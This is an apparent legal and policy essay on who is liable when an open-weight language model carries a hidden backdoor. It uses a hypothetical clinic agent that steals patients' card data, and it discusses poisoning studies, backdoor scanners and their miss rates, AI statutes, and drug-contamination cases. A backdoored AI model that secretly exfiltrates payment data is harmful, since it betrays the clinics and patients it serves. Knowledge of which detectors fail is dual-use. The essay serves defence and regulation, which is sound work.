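The amount of bad data needed to plant a backdoor affects what a developer can reasonably prevent. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this amount in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Penningtons credits the study to Anthropic, but it was a collaboration with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents in the training data to plant the gibberish backdoor.

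Souly and colleagues found that 100 poisoned documents failed to backdoor a model, but 250 worked at every model size tested, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made larger models harder to corrupt. The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

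The result partly excuses a developer that missed the documents. The malicious documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the clean ones were about as long, the largest model's training data contained roughly 155 million documents, and someone who read 10,000 at random would have less than a 2% chance of seeing any of the 250. With the 15 trillion tokens assumed for the clinic's base model, reading a million documents would give only about a 3% chance, if 250 were still enough at that scale. A court should therefore not expect spot checks by human readers to work as a precaution.

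However, the study makes it much harder for a developer to argue that a little bad data is harmless in a huge training set. A data vendor's promise that 99.9% of its text is clean would offer little protection, since the other 0.1% of the largest model's training data would be more than 600 times as much text as the 250 documents. It would also be hard for a developer to call such an attack unforeseeable, because a 2023 paper by Carlini and others, which Souly and colleagues cite, argued that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

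Anthropic argues that defenders have some advantage because the attacker must choose the malicious documents first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. This strengthens the case for expecting developers to carry out these inspections, preferably with automated filters and checks on where the data came from.

The findings would not prove how the clinic agent acquired its backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test agents that steal data. They also did not test whether their backdoors survived the safety training that developers normally apply before release, and further training on clean data slowly weakened a related backdoor. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

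### Duties a developer could reasonably owe

Some AI guidance already describes the kind of oversight that section 711 requires of drug makers. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends a manifest listing each data source with its version, origin, content hash and any processing applied to it. If investigators later found that a website had hosted malicious text, the developer could check whether it had trained on the version containing that text. Penningtons notes that removing the effects of poisoned data often means retraining the model, so records that narrow down the damage could save the developer a lot of money.

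Restricting who can alter the training process helps protect against dishonest employees as well as outsiders. The Coalition warns that anyone with permission to edit stored data could manipulate it. It recommends limiting and logging access, cryptographically signing intermediate versions of a model, and having staff verify the signatures before training continues. These measures would make it difficult for one employee to act unnoticed, though they would not stop a conspiracy among senior managers.

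A duty to test is harder to define, because ordinary benchmarks can miss a backdoor. A developer should therefore use methods designed to expose hidden behaviour as well, and publish what it tried. A statement that it found no backdoor with two named methods would be more useful to a fine-tuner than a general claim that the model is safe. A court could also compare those methods with good practice at the time.

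Finally, someone has to receive reports of problems. The essay on dri.es describes how Drupal's security team handles vulnerabilities in free software that anyone can copy. The team keeps a report confidential while it prepares a fix, then publishes an advisory and tells site owners to upgrade. A model developer could provide a similar contact, though it may have no list of the companies using its model.

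No single law imposes all these duties on every developer. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) comes fairly close, but it is voluntary. It identifies data poisoning as a security risk that distinguishes AI from other software. Under the Code, developers should analyse that threat and check the outside providers they work with. A patient's lawyer could cite the Code as evidence of what careful developers do, and a developer could defend itself by showing that it followed the Code.

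### If the developer could not reasonably have known

If a developer keeps good records, restricts access and uses the best available tests but still releases a backdoored model, a negligence claim against it should fail. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) note that legal responsibility for a machine's failure depends on whether the risk was foreseeable and what precautions the responsible party took. They add that a company in an AI supply chain may not know it has created a risk, which might appear only when different companies' technologies interact.

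The developer cannot claim this defence just because nobody could have guessed the trigger. Negligence usually depends on whether the general type of harm was foreseeable, and published research has made hidden backdoors a known risk. The defence depends on whether any reasonable precaution would have prevented the harm. A developer that kept no records could know as little about the backdoor as one that kept excellent records, but it would be partly responsible for its ignorance.

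An innocent developer can also become culpable later. If it receives a credible report of the backdoor and keeps offering the model without a warning, patients harmed after that have a new and stronger claim against it.

### What AI statutes now require

The main AI statutes base a developer's duties on how much computing power it used in training, measured in arithmetic operations, and in some cases on its revenue.

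| Law | In force | Developers covered | Most relevant duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Roughly, those whose models took more than 10²³ operations | Documentation and a public summary of training data |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Same dates | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Adversarial testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
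| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Above 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Large frontier developers, above $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

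The clinic's base model took an assumed 7.2 × 10²³ operations to train. That meets the compute criterion for a general-purpose model in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, but it is about one-fourteenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and less than a hundredth of California's threshold. Most of the duties in the table would therefore not apply to the model's developer.

The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as amended to July 2026, requires developers to document how they trained and tested a model. Under the Act's annexes, they must also document where the data came from and how they cleaned it, so this is the general duty most relevant to poisoning. But developers are exempt from this duty if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and information on its use. They must still adopt a copyright policy,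 publish a summary of the training data and cooperate with regulators. None of these duties involves looking for a backdoor, though the summary might help investigators afterwards.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Their developers can demonstrate compliance by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). Signatories must assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The list does not include data-stealing backdoors, though a sufficiently dangerous one might fall under cyberattacks or loss of control. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that a signatory's safety measures can include filtering and cleaning training data.

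The Code's reporting rules are closer to what the clinics would need. Signatories must tell companies that modify their models how to report serious incidents. A signatory that learns that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach has five days to notify the EU's AI Office, and must eventually provide a root cause analysis. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Code may shape expectations outside Europe as a minimum standard. An American court could treat it as evidence of what reasonable care requires of the largest developers, but it would be a demanding standard for a small one.

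California's law focuses on catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The theft from the clinics would be a hundredth of that dollar threshold. The law does require every developer above the compute threshold to publish a way to contact it, and it forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties under it, so patients would have to sue under other laws. Illinois's audits could be more useful if auditors asked about tampering with training data, but they are more than a year away.

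Being based abroad does not exempt a developer from these laws. The EU's rules apply to anyone who places a model on the EU market, as the AI & Data Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. A developer from outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there, according to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), but the Act also exempts open-source models without systemic risk from this requirement. California does not limit its definition to American companies, and New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A fine may still be hard to collect from a company with no local office or assets.

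Europe's enforcement powers are also new. Developers' duties began on August 2, 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, reports that the EU's postponement of its rules for high-risk systems did not change the enforcement date. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so an older base model could remain in use for some time before its developer faced any of these duties.

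### Whether a free release reduces the duty

A developer that gave its model away might argue that it owes less care than a company that sells one, and older American law gives this argument some support. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, published in 1965, people who give or lend an object are responsible for dangers they know about or have reason to know about. Those who supply an object for their own business purposes must also take reasonable care to discover its dangers. These rules concern physical objects and bodily harm, so they are only a guide. They suggest that releasing a model for free does not excuse planting a backdoor but might excuse failing to look for one.

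The donor rule makes most sense for someone who passes on an object that somebody else made, such as a neighbour who lends you a ladder and has no special knowledge of how the factory built it. A developer who releases a model for free still made it, chose the data and may be the only party able to inspect that data.

The argument also depends on the assumption that the developer gained nothing. This may be true of a student who uploads a model, but a company may release one to attract customers to its paid services, recruit researchers or make its technology the industry's default. The AI Act's definition of a provider already covers companies that release models ["whether for payment or free of charge"](Springlex's *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*).

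An explanatory passage in the Act adds that developers who make money from a model in other ways, such as by selling technical support, should not benefit from the open-source exemptions.

Developers publish test results and descriptions so that others will rely on them, and a downloader cannot check the training data for itself. This weakens the premise that whoever downloads a free model accepts the risk, even though the fine-tuner chose the model and its licence probably disclaimed any warranty. A developer that clearly stated it had not looked for backdoors would have a better argument, because relying on the model's safety would then be less reasonable. The patients did not accept the risk, since they probably did not know which model their clinic used.

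The strongest consideration in the developer's favour is that a heavy duty could harm open research. A university group that feared a $10 million claim might stop releasing models, and outsiders would then have fewer to study. Cohere could examine Qwen's behaviour closely because Alibaba had published the weights. A heavy duty might also leave fewer developers in the market, because small companies could afford insurance and lawyers less easily than large ones.

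This is a good reason to adjust the duty to the developer's resources and the model's likely use, but not to abolish it. The essay on dri.es favours open release by default but still holds developers responsible for testing and release decisions. A student could reasonably owe little more than an honest description, a record of the data and a warning about known problems. A company that promotes its free model to businesses should owe roughly the same care as one that charges for its model, because the businesses' customers face the same danger.

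## Judging what the fine-tuner should have checked

Although a fine-tuner usually cannot inspect the developer's training data, it chooses which model to download, decides what the finished product can do, and can test that product before customers use it. If the patients sued the clinic agent's fine-tuner for negligence, they would have to name a precaution it should have taken.

The fine-tuner's liability for negligence may depend on whether a court thinks a backdoor is more like the contaminant in heparin or the diethylene glycol in syrup. The heparin companies could argue that the accepted tests could not detect the contaminant. Companies that have sold syrup containing diethylene glycol usually have a much weaker excuse, because an ordinary laboratory can detect it.

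### Poisoned syrups from 1937 to 2025

Diethylene glycol is a sweet, colourless industrial solvent that destroys the kidneys. Ethylene glycol, used in antifreeze, is a related chemical with similar effects. Both look like glycerin and propylene glycol, the harmless liquids drug makers use as a base for syrups, but cost less.

In 1937 the American company Massengill dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol without checking whether the solvent was safe. More than 100 people died, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Massengill had chosen the solvent itself, and no supplier had deceived it.

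Later cases mostly involved contaminated or mislabelled ingredients. In 2022, Indian-made syrups containing the two poisons were linked to the deaths of about 70 children in Gambia and dozens in Uzbekistan. More than 200 children died in Indonesia the same year after taking syrups made there. In 2025, more than 20 children died in India after taking a cough syrup called Coldrif. Government chemists found that it was almost half diethylene glycol.

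The Indonesian case has the best account of the supply chain. The Star's *What led to the cough syrup deaths* (2023) draws on a 373-page criminal judgment about Afi Farma, one of the syrup makers. During a global shortage of propylene glycol in 2021, a small supplier of soap ingredients, CV Samudera Chemical, began selling industrial ethylene glycol in its place. It downloaded the logo of Dow, a major manufacturer, and put it on the drums. A distributor, CV Anugerah Perdana, certified several batches for pharmaceutical use without testing them. The liquid then passed through Afi Farma's direct supplier and into 70 batches of syrup. Police later found that some of the ingredients were up to 99% ethylene glycol, compared with an international safety limit of 0.1%.

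### What the Indonesian courts decided

Courts convicted people at every stage of this chain.

| Company | What it did | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| CV Samudera Chemical | Relabelled the ethylene glycol | 10 years for two people |
| CV Anugerah Perdana | Issued certificates without testing | 10 years for two officials |
| PT Tirta Buana Kemindo | Sold the ingredient to Afi Farma | 4 years each for two pharmacists |
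| Afi Farma | Made the syrup without testing the ingredient | 2 years each for four executives |

The Afi Farma executives were also fined 1 billion rupiah (about $64,000) each, according to Antara's *Empat terdakwa kasus obat sirup di Kediri divonis dua tahun penjara*. The pharmacists' sentences come from a 2024 judgment published by Indonesia's Supreme Court, the Mahkamah Agung. The exhibits suggest that the pharmacists worked for Tirta Buana Kemindo. They include 16 certificates of analysis in Dow's name, as well as written procedures for receiving goods and handling counterfeits, which evidently did not protect the pharmacists.

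People closer to the patient received lighter sentences, but different courts imposed them, so the pattern was not deliberate. The distributor's punishment is more instructive. Its officials had not relabeled the drums, but they received the same sentence as the people who did, after their company vouched for a liquid it had not tested.

Afi Farma denied negligence and appealed. It had followed an older edition of Indonesia's drug standards, which set no limit for ethylene glycol, although a 2020 edition did. The regulator had approved its product in 2021 without seeing a test result. The criminal court called that approval thoughtless but still convicted the executives.

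More than 20 families also brought a civil claim. In August 2024 a Jakarta court found Afi Farma and CV Samudera at fault, as Reuters' *Indonesia court finds drugmakers at fault over toxic cough syrup, awards parents* (2024) reported. It ordered them to pay 50 million rupiah (about $3,200) for each child who died and 60 million for each child injured. The parents had asked for 3.4 billion rupiah for each death. The court cleared the health ministry and the drug regulator, and the published document gave no reasons.

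The ruling is therefore an example of a court holding responsible both the source of a contaminant and the company that failed to test for it. It does not explain how the judges weighed fraud against carelessness. *Gagal Ginjal Akut 2022 Jadi Sejarah Kelam, BPOM Perketat Pengawasan* (Suciatiningrum, 2026) reports that the regulator has since tightened its manufacturing and certification rules.

### When a drug maker may trust a certificate

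American regulations set out how far a drug maker may rely on its supplier's word. Under 21 CFR 211.84, the company must normally test every ingredient for purity, strength and quality. It may accept the supplier's report of analysis instead if it does two things:

- It runs at least one specific identity test itself, to confirm that the ingredient is what the label claims.
- It establishes that the supplier's analyses are reliable, by checking the results at appropriate intervals.

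This compromise is sensible because repeating every test at every stage would be wasteful, but a certificate provides no protection if the supplier is lying or has copied somebody else's. An identity test at Afi Farma would have exposed a drum of almost pure antifreeze, regardless of the logo on it.

In 2023 the FDA issued guidance on glycerin, propylene glycol and other ingredients at high risk of contamination with diethylene glycol or ethylene glycol. For several of them, the official identity test limits these contaminants to 0.1%, so a company cannot rely on its supplier for that part of the test. The guidance recommends testing a sample from every container in every lot. If a dishonest supplier has filled the containers from different sources, a clean sample from one is weak evidence that the next is clean.

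### The equivalent check on a model

Comparing the downloaded file's hash with the one the developer published is the nearest equivalent to confirming a drum's contents. It takes almost no effort and would detect any change by a repackager. A fine-tuner that used a stranger's altered copy without making the comparison would be in much the same position as Afi Farma, because a routine check would have shown that the file was mislabelled. Some developers publish no hash, but the fine-tuner can then at least download the model from the developer's own account.

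A fine-tuner can also check the developer's reliability by rerunning a few of its published tests. If the results differ greatly from the published ones, that would suggest a mislabelled file or an unreliable developer, but matching results would not rule out a backdoor.

An equivalent of the diethylene glycol limit for backdoors is much harder to find. Chemists can test for that poison because they know which molecule to look for, and it is present in every sample from a contaminated drum. A tester who does not know a backdoor's trigger would have to guess it, as *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) points out.

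### How well detection tools work

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's scanner, the most promising published tool for finding backdoors without guessing the trigger. Models tend to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor, and they often repeat some of those examples when given only the text that normally comes just before a user's message. The scanner prompts the model this way, collects 510 outputs, looks for recurring strings, and tests whether any of them produces the internal patterns typical of a trigger. It then checks whether the best candidates change the model's answers.

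The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, and five of six with backdoors that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 5% of clean models would still have about a 51% chance of passing all 13.

Microsoft's scanner also performed better on some models than others. It found every backdoor in one family of 12 models but only four of six in another. Two rival tools did worse on the models where Bullwinkel and colleagues compared them with it. One of them, ICLScan, caught only a third of the backdoors in the first family.

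The clinic agent would be a harder test. Bullwinkel and colleagues used a separate program to recognise insecure code, and a fine-tuner would similarly need some way to recognise an attempted theft. The researchers mainly studied fixed trigger phrases, and they acknowledge that an attacker could adapt. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one layer of a wider defence.

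In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a trusted model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then looked for other prompts on which the two disagreed. The trusted model has no chance to learn the hidden behaviour from ordinary prompts, so prompts near the trigger should produce unusually large differences. The method detected several kinds of backdoor, and an attempt to hide a backdoor from it also weakened the backdoor.

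But the method ranks prompts for a person to inspect and does not classify a model as safe or unsafe. The pool of test prompts also included a few groups chosen because they were close to the triggers. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence that one of their own backdoored models had memorised its poisoned examples, so Microsoft's scanner might miss such a model.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test, using about 800 backdoored models built for the study, with up to 70 billion parameters. It assumes that the defender knows what harmful behaviour to look for but not the trigger. One method inserted about 24,000 candidate words or word fragments into test prompts and ranked them by how often they produced the harmful behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17.

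Those results are better than a fine-tuner could expect, because Hughes and colleagues had put the real trigger on the list. If a trigger combined two items from such a list, there would be 576 million combinations. A trigger can also be a subject, such as a named person, with no special phrase to find. Three automated methods that searched for triggers without a list never recovered the real one. Hughes and colleagues concluded that no method reliably finds every backdoor.

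False alarms are a serious problem even when a tool catches every attack. Boisvert and colleagues tested Watch the Weights, which learns a model's internal activity during harmless tasks and flags tasks that produce different activity. They also tested guardrail models, which screen text for harmful content, on training data containing examples meant to plant a backdoor.

| Tool and test | What it flags | Attacks caught | Harmless items flagged |
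|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft scanner, fixed outputs | Models | 88% | 0 of 13 |
| Watch the Weights, τ-Bench | Tasks during use | 100% | 97% |
| Watch the Weights, WebArena | Tasks during use | 100% | 100% |
| AprielGuard, τ-Bench | Training examples | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard, τ-Bench | Training examples | 7.8% | 51.8% |
| Granite Guardian, τ-Bench | Training examples | 0% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3Guard, τ-Bench | Training examples | 0% | 0.2% |

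If the clinic agent handled 10,000 harmless conversations a day, a tool that flagged 97% of them would raise 9,700 false alarms. Boisvert and colleagues blame Watch the Weights' false alarms on the data they used to define what was normal. For τ-Bench, the data was mostly general examples of tool use, so ordinary airline requests looked abnormal. The clinic company might get better results by using its own conversations to define what is normal. GPT-OSS-Safeguard would probably do poorly on those conversations, since it often reacted to the addresses and card numbers in harmless τ-Bench data.

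The guardrail AprielGuard did much better against another attack, in which a tampered website introduced bad examples into training data. It caught 69.3% of them and flagged no harmless examples, but the ones it missed were enough to plant a backdoor. Li and colleagues found more generally that defences built for one stage of fine-tuning rarely work against attacks at another.

A fine-tuner is more likely to find a backdoor if it first decides what it most wants to prevent. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* points out that models have many harmless behaviours that resemble backdoors, such as switching to Spanish when the prompt begins "Respond Spanish:". A search for any hidden rule would therefore produce many false alarms. The clinic company's agent handles payment details, so misuse of those details is an obvious place to start.

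### What a positive result would mean

Suppose that one in every 1,000 models has a backdoor, and a test catches 90% of backdoors but also flags 5% of clean models. These rates are invented, because nobody knows how common backdoors are. Among 100,000 models, the results would be:

| | Backdoored | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 4,995 |
| Passed | 10 | 94,905 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged models have a backdoor, so a positive result is right about 1.8% of the time:

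90 ÷ (90 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8%

The test is still useful, because a pass reduces the chance of a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,500. If a second test with the same error rates also flagged the model, the probability of a backdoor would rise to about 24%, assuming the two tests made independent mistakes. Their mistakes probably would not be independent if both tests looked for the same internal pattern.

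A fine-tuner should not ignore a positive result just because it is probably wrong. A 1.8% chance of a $10 million loss is an expected loss of about $180,000, which easily justifies a closer look or a switch to another free model. If the company went ahead without doing either, the patients would have a much stronger negligence claim than if it had never run the test. That could discourage testing, but a court could reduce the problem by also treating failure to run a cheap, reliable test as careless.

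How reliable a positive result is also depends on where the model came from. If one in 20 copies from anonymous uploaders had a backdoor, a positive result from the same test would be correct about 49% of the time.

### Whether each fine-tuner should pay for screening

The *Carroll Towing* formula also applies to screening by a fine-tuner. Suppose thorough screening costs $20,000, with the same invented rates and a possible loss of $10 million:

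1/1,000 × 90% × $10 million = $9,000

Screening prevents an expected loss of only $9,000, so a fine-tuner acting alone would not be careless to skip it. That conclusion changes if 1,000 fine-tuners build similar products on the same model.

| | Cost of screening | Expected loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
| One fine-tuner screens for itself | $20,000 | $9,000 |
| All 1,000 screen separately | $20 million | $9 million |
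| The developer screens once for all 1,000 | $20,000 | $9 million |

These figures support Hacker and Holweg's case for acting at the source, as long as the developer is honest. A developer that planted the backdoor will skip the test or lie about the result. The Indonesian distributor was also well placed to test the ingredient before it reached any syrup maker, but it issued certificates without testing it. Screening at the source also misses a backdoor that a repackager adds later, and could miss one that stays dormant until fine-tuning.

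Applying the formula to each company separately could therefore leave the patients with no one who had a duty to screen the model. The developer cannot be trusted to do it, and each fine-tuner can show that doing it alone costs too much. Fine-tuners could solve this by sharing the cost of an independent laboratory. A $20,000 screening split among 1,000 companies would cost each of them $20, and a company that refused to join would struggle to defend that decision. No such arrangement appears to be standard practice, so a court might hesitate to blame one fine-tuner for its absence.

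The calculation is also sensitive to numbers that nobody can measure well. Screening becomes worthwhile for a single fine-tuner if the chance of a backdoor is above about one in 450, or if the possible loss is above about $22 million. A company whose agent handles payments for thousands of clinics could easily lose more than that. But attackers who test their backdoors against public scanners would reduce the 90% detection rate, and each false alarm could force a company to delay its product or replace a good model.

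Averages also don't show whether the losses would occur together. If all 1,000 fine-tuners use one backdoored model, they could all suffer the loss at once, for a total of $10 billion. The expected loss per company is the same as if the risks were independent, but perhaps few of the companies could pay. A court can use the formula to judge whether a precaution was worth its cost, but not whether the victims could collect.

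### Precautions that work when detection fails

A fine-tuner can reduce the harm from a backdoor without finding it. The clinic agent could send patients to a payment company's page and receive only a confirmation that they had paid, so it would have no card numbers to leak. The fine-tuner could also let the agent contact only an approved list of outside addresses.

These limits must cover more than internet access. Boisvert and colleagues note that if an agent cannot contact an outside server, a backdoor might instead make it delete data, change permissions or email private information through an approved service. The fine-tuner should therefore remove tools the agent does not need and require a person to approve unusual or irreversible actions.

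Access limits are easy to justify because they also protect against other dangers, such as prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material the agent reads. When Boisvert and colleagues tried this on agents they had not yet trained on poisoned data, the agents leaked information in 17% of τ-Bench tasks and 41% of WebArena tasks. A company should already be defending against prompt injection, even if it thinks a backdoor is very unlikely.

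Logs can limit the damage if an attack succeeds. An alert after the first unexpected transfer might confine the loss to one clinic, while a theft discovered months later could affect all 200. The fine-tuner should record the exact model version, each tool call and each destination, but mask card numbers so the log does not become another target. The fine-tuner also needs a way to shut the agent down quickly.

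Choosing a source carefully is the easiest precaution. A reasonable fine-tuner would favour a developer that identifies itself, describes its training data and accepts reports of problems. It would also keep the original download and scan the accompanying files for malicious code.

To win a negligence claim, the patients would have to match the missing precaution to the way the backdoor entered.

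| Where the backdoor came from | Check with the best chance of finding it |
|---|---|
| Developer, or data it trained on | Backdoor scan of the base model |
| Repackager | Hash comparison |
| Dormant behaviour in the base model | Scan repeated after fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuner's own data | Review of data sources and screening of examples |

Skipping the hash comparison would be careless, but it would not have caused the theft if the developer's original file already contained the backdoor. Similarly, the patients could not base a claim on the fine-tuner's failure to scan the model without evidence that a scan would probably have caught this backdoor. An expert could test this by running the scanner on the preserved model, although the scanner version available at the time of release might have been less capable.

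The patients' best argument may be that the agent had access to card numbers it did not need. They would have to prove only that an ordinary restriction would have prevented the theft, not that anyone could have found the backdoor. This is an inference from general negligence law.

### Rules for companies that build in outside components

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements, has a rule similar to the drug maker's duty to check ingredients. Under Article 13(5), a manufacturer must exercise due diligence when using third-party components so that they do not compromise the product's security. This explicitly includes free and open-source software that was not supplied commercially. A fine-tuner covered by the Act could not defend itself by saying it paid nothing for a component.

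An explanatory passage in the Act says that the appropriate level of diligence depends on the risk. A court or regulator might therefore expect more testing, or tighter limits on access, for a model that handles payments than for one that suggests recipes. The passage suggests checking whether the component receives regular security updates, looking for it in databases of known vulnerabilities, and running additional security tests. The database check would rarely help with a new backdoor, because nobody would have reported it yet.

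A manufacturer that discovers a vulnerability in a component must also report it to whoever makes or maintains the component. If one fine-tuner found the clinic agent's backdoor, reporting it to the developer could help protect other fine-tuners, provided the developer was honest. A manufacturer that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

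The due-diligence rule does not apply until December 11, 2027, although manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since September 2026. It is uncertain whether the due-diligence rule will cover the clinic agent. The Act defines software as computer code, and a fine-tuner might argue that a file of weights does not qualify. A service that customers use only through a website can fall outside the Act, but software that the clinics install would be more clearly covered.

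US and allied security agencies issued joint guidance on AI supply chains in March 2026. It does not bind private companies, but either side could cite it, like the UK government's voluntary code for developers, as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

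## Repackagers and hosting sites, and how a model is withdrawn

A repackager or a hosting site can pass a backdoored model to thousands of companies without having trained it or built a product on it. If a patient complained, either could reply that one company made the model and another chose to use it. A drug company's president made a similar argument in the 1940s and lost.

### Shipping another company's drug under your own label

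The Buffalo Pharmacal Company bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them and shipped them under its own label. Prosecutors charged the company and its president, Joseph Dotterweich, with two counts of shipping misbranded drugs and one of shipping an adulterated drug. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich on all three counts. An appeals court overturned his conviction because it thought the offence applied only to the company. The U.S. Supreme Court reinstated the conviction by five votes to four in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943).

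The majority held that anyone with a responsible share in shipping an adulterated drug commits the offence, even without "awareness of some wrongdoing". The justices accepted that this could be hard on honest people, but thought Congress had preferred to burden those who at least had an opportunity to inform themselves, rather than "the innocent public who are wholly helpless". Justice Frank Murphy, dissenting, pointed out that nothing showed Dotterweich had known about the shipments. He argued that guilt is personal, and that courts should not convict a manager because of his position unless Congress has clearly told them to.

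In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Court applied the rule to the president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees, after inspectors found signs of rodents in its Baltimore warehouse. Park said he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates". The Court let prosecutors rebut this with a letter the FDA had sent him about similar conditions in Philadelphia the year before the Baltimore inspection. He was fined $50 on each of five counts. The Court held that senior managers must look for violations, correct them and take steps to prevent them, although a manager who was powerless to prevent a violation has a defence.

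A repackager that compresses a model and uploads it under its own name is much like Buffalo Pharmacal. Although it did not make the model, it handled the file and could have compared it with the original. A hosting site stores files under their uploaders' names, so it could argue that it is more like a trucking company, and US drug law exempts ordinary carriers. However, hosting sites also help users choose between models by showing how popular each one is, which trucking companies do not do for the products they carry.

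These cases interpret a drug statute. No American statute appears to make it a crime to unknowingly pass on a backdoored model, so they are more useful to legislators than to a prosecutor. Copying the rule exactly would also be harsh, because Murphy's objection is much stronger for a hobbyist who compresses models than for the head of a drug business.

### How the guaranty clause protects an honest recipient

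Dotterweich's company had no guaranty, a supplier's signed promise that its goods are not adulterated. Under Title 21 of the U.S. Code, a guaranty protects a company that ships an adulterated drug from the basic criminal penalty, which is up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. The protection applies only if:

- the company received the drug in good faith
- the supplier signed the guaranty and gave a name and address
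- the supplier resides in the United States
- the guaranty states that the drug is not adulterated or misbranded under the Act

The clause moves the risk up the supply chain. Giving a false guaranty is a separate offence under the U.S. Code, except for someone who relied on an equivalent guaranty from their own supplier. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Walsh* (1947) concerned this charge against the owner of a San Diego business, Kelp Laboratories, which had guaranteed all its future shipments to a Hollywood company. If each seller relies on the one before it, the risk ends up with the first American company to sign, because a guaranty signed by a foreign supplier does not count. A company that imported crude heparin from a Chinese consolidator could not have used the consolidator's guaranty as a defence.

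If this rule were copied for AI, it would not protect a company that downloaded a model directly from a developer in China. An American repackager could sign a guaranty for the model, but would then bear the risk itself.

A guaranty does not protect a company that intended to defraud or mislead, and it does not stop patients from suing. The Court in *Dotterweich* did not decide what happens when a company holds a guaranty but makes its own claims on the label. A repackager that advertised a copied model as safe would raise the same question.

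Under the statute, someone who receives a drug and delivers it in good faith escapes the basic penalty unless they refuse an official request for the supplier's name and address and any delivery documents. A similar rule could work well for hosting sites, which would not be punished for honest distribution as long as they could identify the uploader. Sites that know their uploaders only by username would have to collect more information.

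### What a signed statement about a model would have to promise

In the FDA's suggested guaranty, published in the eCFR, the supplier promises without qualification that goods are not adulterated on the date it ships them. The guaranty can cover a single shipment or all future ones, and it lapses if the goods become adulterated after delivery.

No existing test could justify a promise that a model has no backdoor. A supplier could still make the promise and accept the consequences of being wrong, but someone who gives a model away has little reason to do that. The Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013, which governs the tracing of prescription drugs, requires each seller to make a more modest statement, which includes confirming that it did not knowingly ship a suspect product. More people would be willing to sign such a statement about a model, but it would offer less protection, because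 a supplier can honestly sign it for a product it doesn't know is defective, as Baxter could have for every contaminated vial it sold before the first reports of reactions.

A useful statement for a model would probably combine facts that others can check with a limited promise. It could contain:

- a hash of every file supplied, including any settings and text that accompany the weights
- the source of the model and a hash of the original
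- every change the signer made, in enough detail for someone else to repeat it
- the backdoor tests the signer ran, and their results
- a promise that the signer added no hidden behaviour and knows of none
- the signer's name, address and contact for reports

An honest repackager could sign this at little risk. Anyone who doubted it could often repeat the compression and compare the results.

A developer's statement would also need to cover dormant backdoors, including behaviour that emerges after ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data. If it used the drug wording, the developer could argue that the guaranty lapsed once fine-tuning made the model dangerous. The fine-tuner would sign a new statement for its own product, because the original hashes would no longer match.

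Without new legislation, none of these statements would protect anyone from prosecution. They could still serve as evidence of care, and a knowingly false one could support a fraud claim.

### How much of the supply passes through repackagers

Developers usually publish a model at full precision, which makes the files large. Most people who want to run it on ordinary computers need a compressed version, and they often get one from a volunteer. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Hugging Face had more than 1.8 million files in GGUF, a format for compressed models, across about 180,000 repositories. GGUF accounted for about 89.5% of the compressed models on the site.

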